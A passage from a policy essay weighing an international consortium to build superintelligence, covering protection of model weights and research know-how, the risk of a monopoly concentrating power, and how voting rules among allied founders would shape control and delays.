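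Encrypting the weights would not protect ideas either. An engineer who remembers how to make training more efficient can take that knowledge home without copying a file. If training efficiency improves sixfold a year, a rival that learned of seven months of secret improvements would cut the compute it needs by a factor of about 2.8. It would still need chips to use them and its own researchers to go further, so a single theft is more likely to shorten the lead than to end it.

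Forethought expects a joint project to be harder to protect than an American government project, because more countries would take part, but better protected than today's private companies. That seems reasonable if the members impose one strict security standard. If each member insisted on sending its own engineers and running its own site, the advantage over private companies would be much smaller.

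### Would a monopoly concentrate too much power?

A consortium that prevented every rival could still be a mistake, because competition gives customers and governments alternatives, and a single developer of superintelligence might become too strong for anyone to control. Forethought shares this worry but thinks a coalition of democracies would be less likely to become a dictatorship than one country acting alone, since each member would demand protection against the others. The draft treaty would also forbid the project from making an AI loyal to any single country or person.

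Scher and colleagues concede that tracking chips and researchers would give governments powers that an authoritarian could abuse. But they think the present course is worse, because it could leave the most powerful technology in the hands of one to ten people. Bostrom similarly objects to control by one country's government, because an American state project would exclude about 96 per cent of the world's population from ownership. Shares would at least be open to anyone who could afford them, though many people could not.

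These arguments show that a monopoly need not be worse than the alternatives, but they depend heavily on the monopoly's rules. With the founders' agreement in force, the project could release a model only if five of the eight allies supported the United States, whereas under the draft treaty as written, the United States might not need any allied support. An ally would have good reason to refuse that treaty even if it liked everything else in the plan.

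Checks on American power would also slow the project. If four founders could block a major decision, the project would sometimes stall while a rival seven months behind kept working. Forethought would limit these delays by letting the United States decide day-to-day questions. A government more worried about Washington than about China would probably want more exceptions to that rule.
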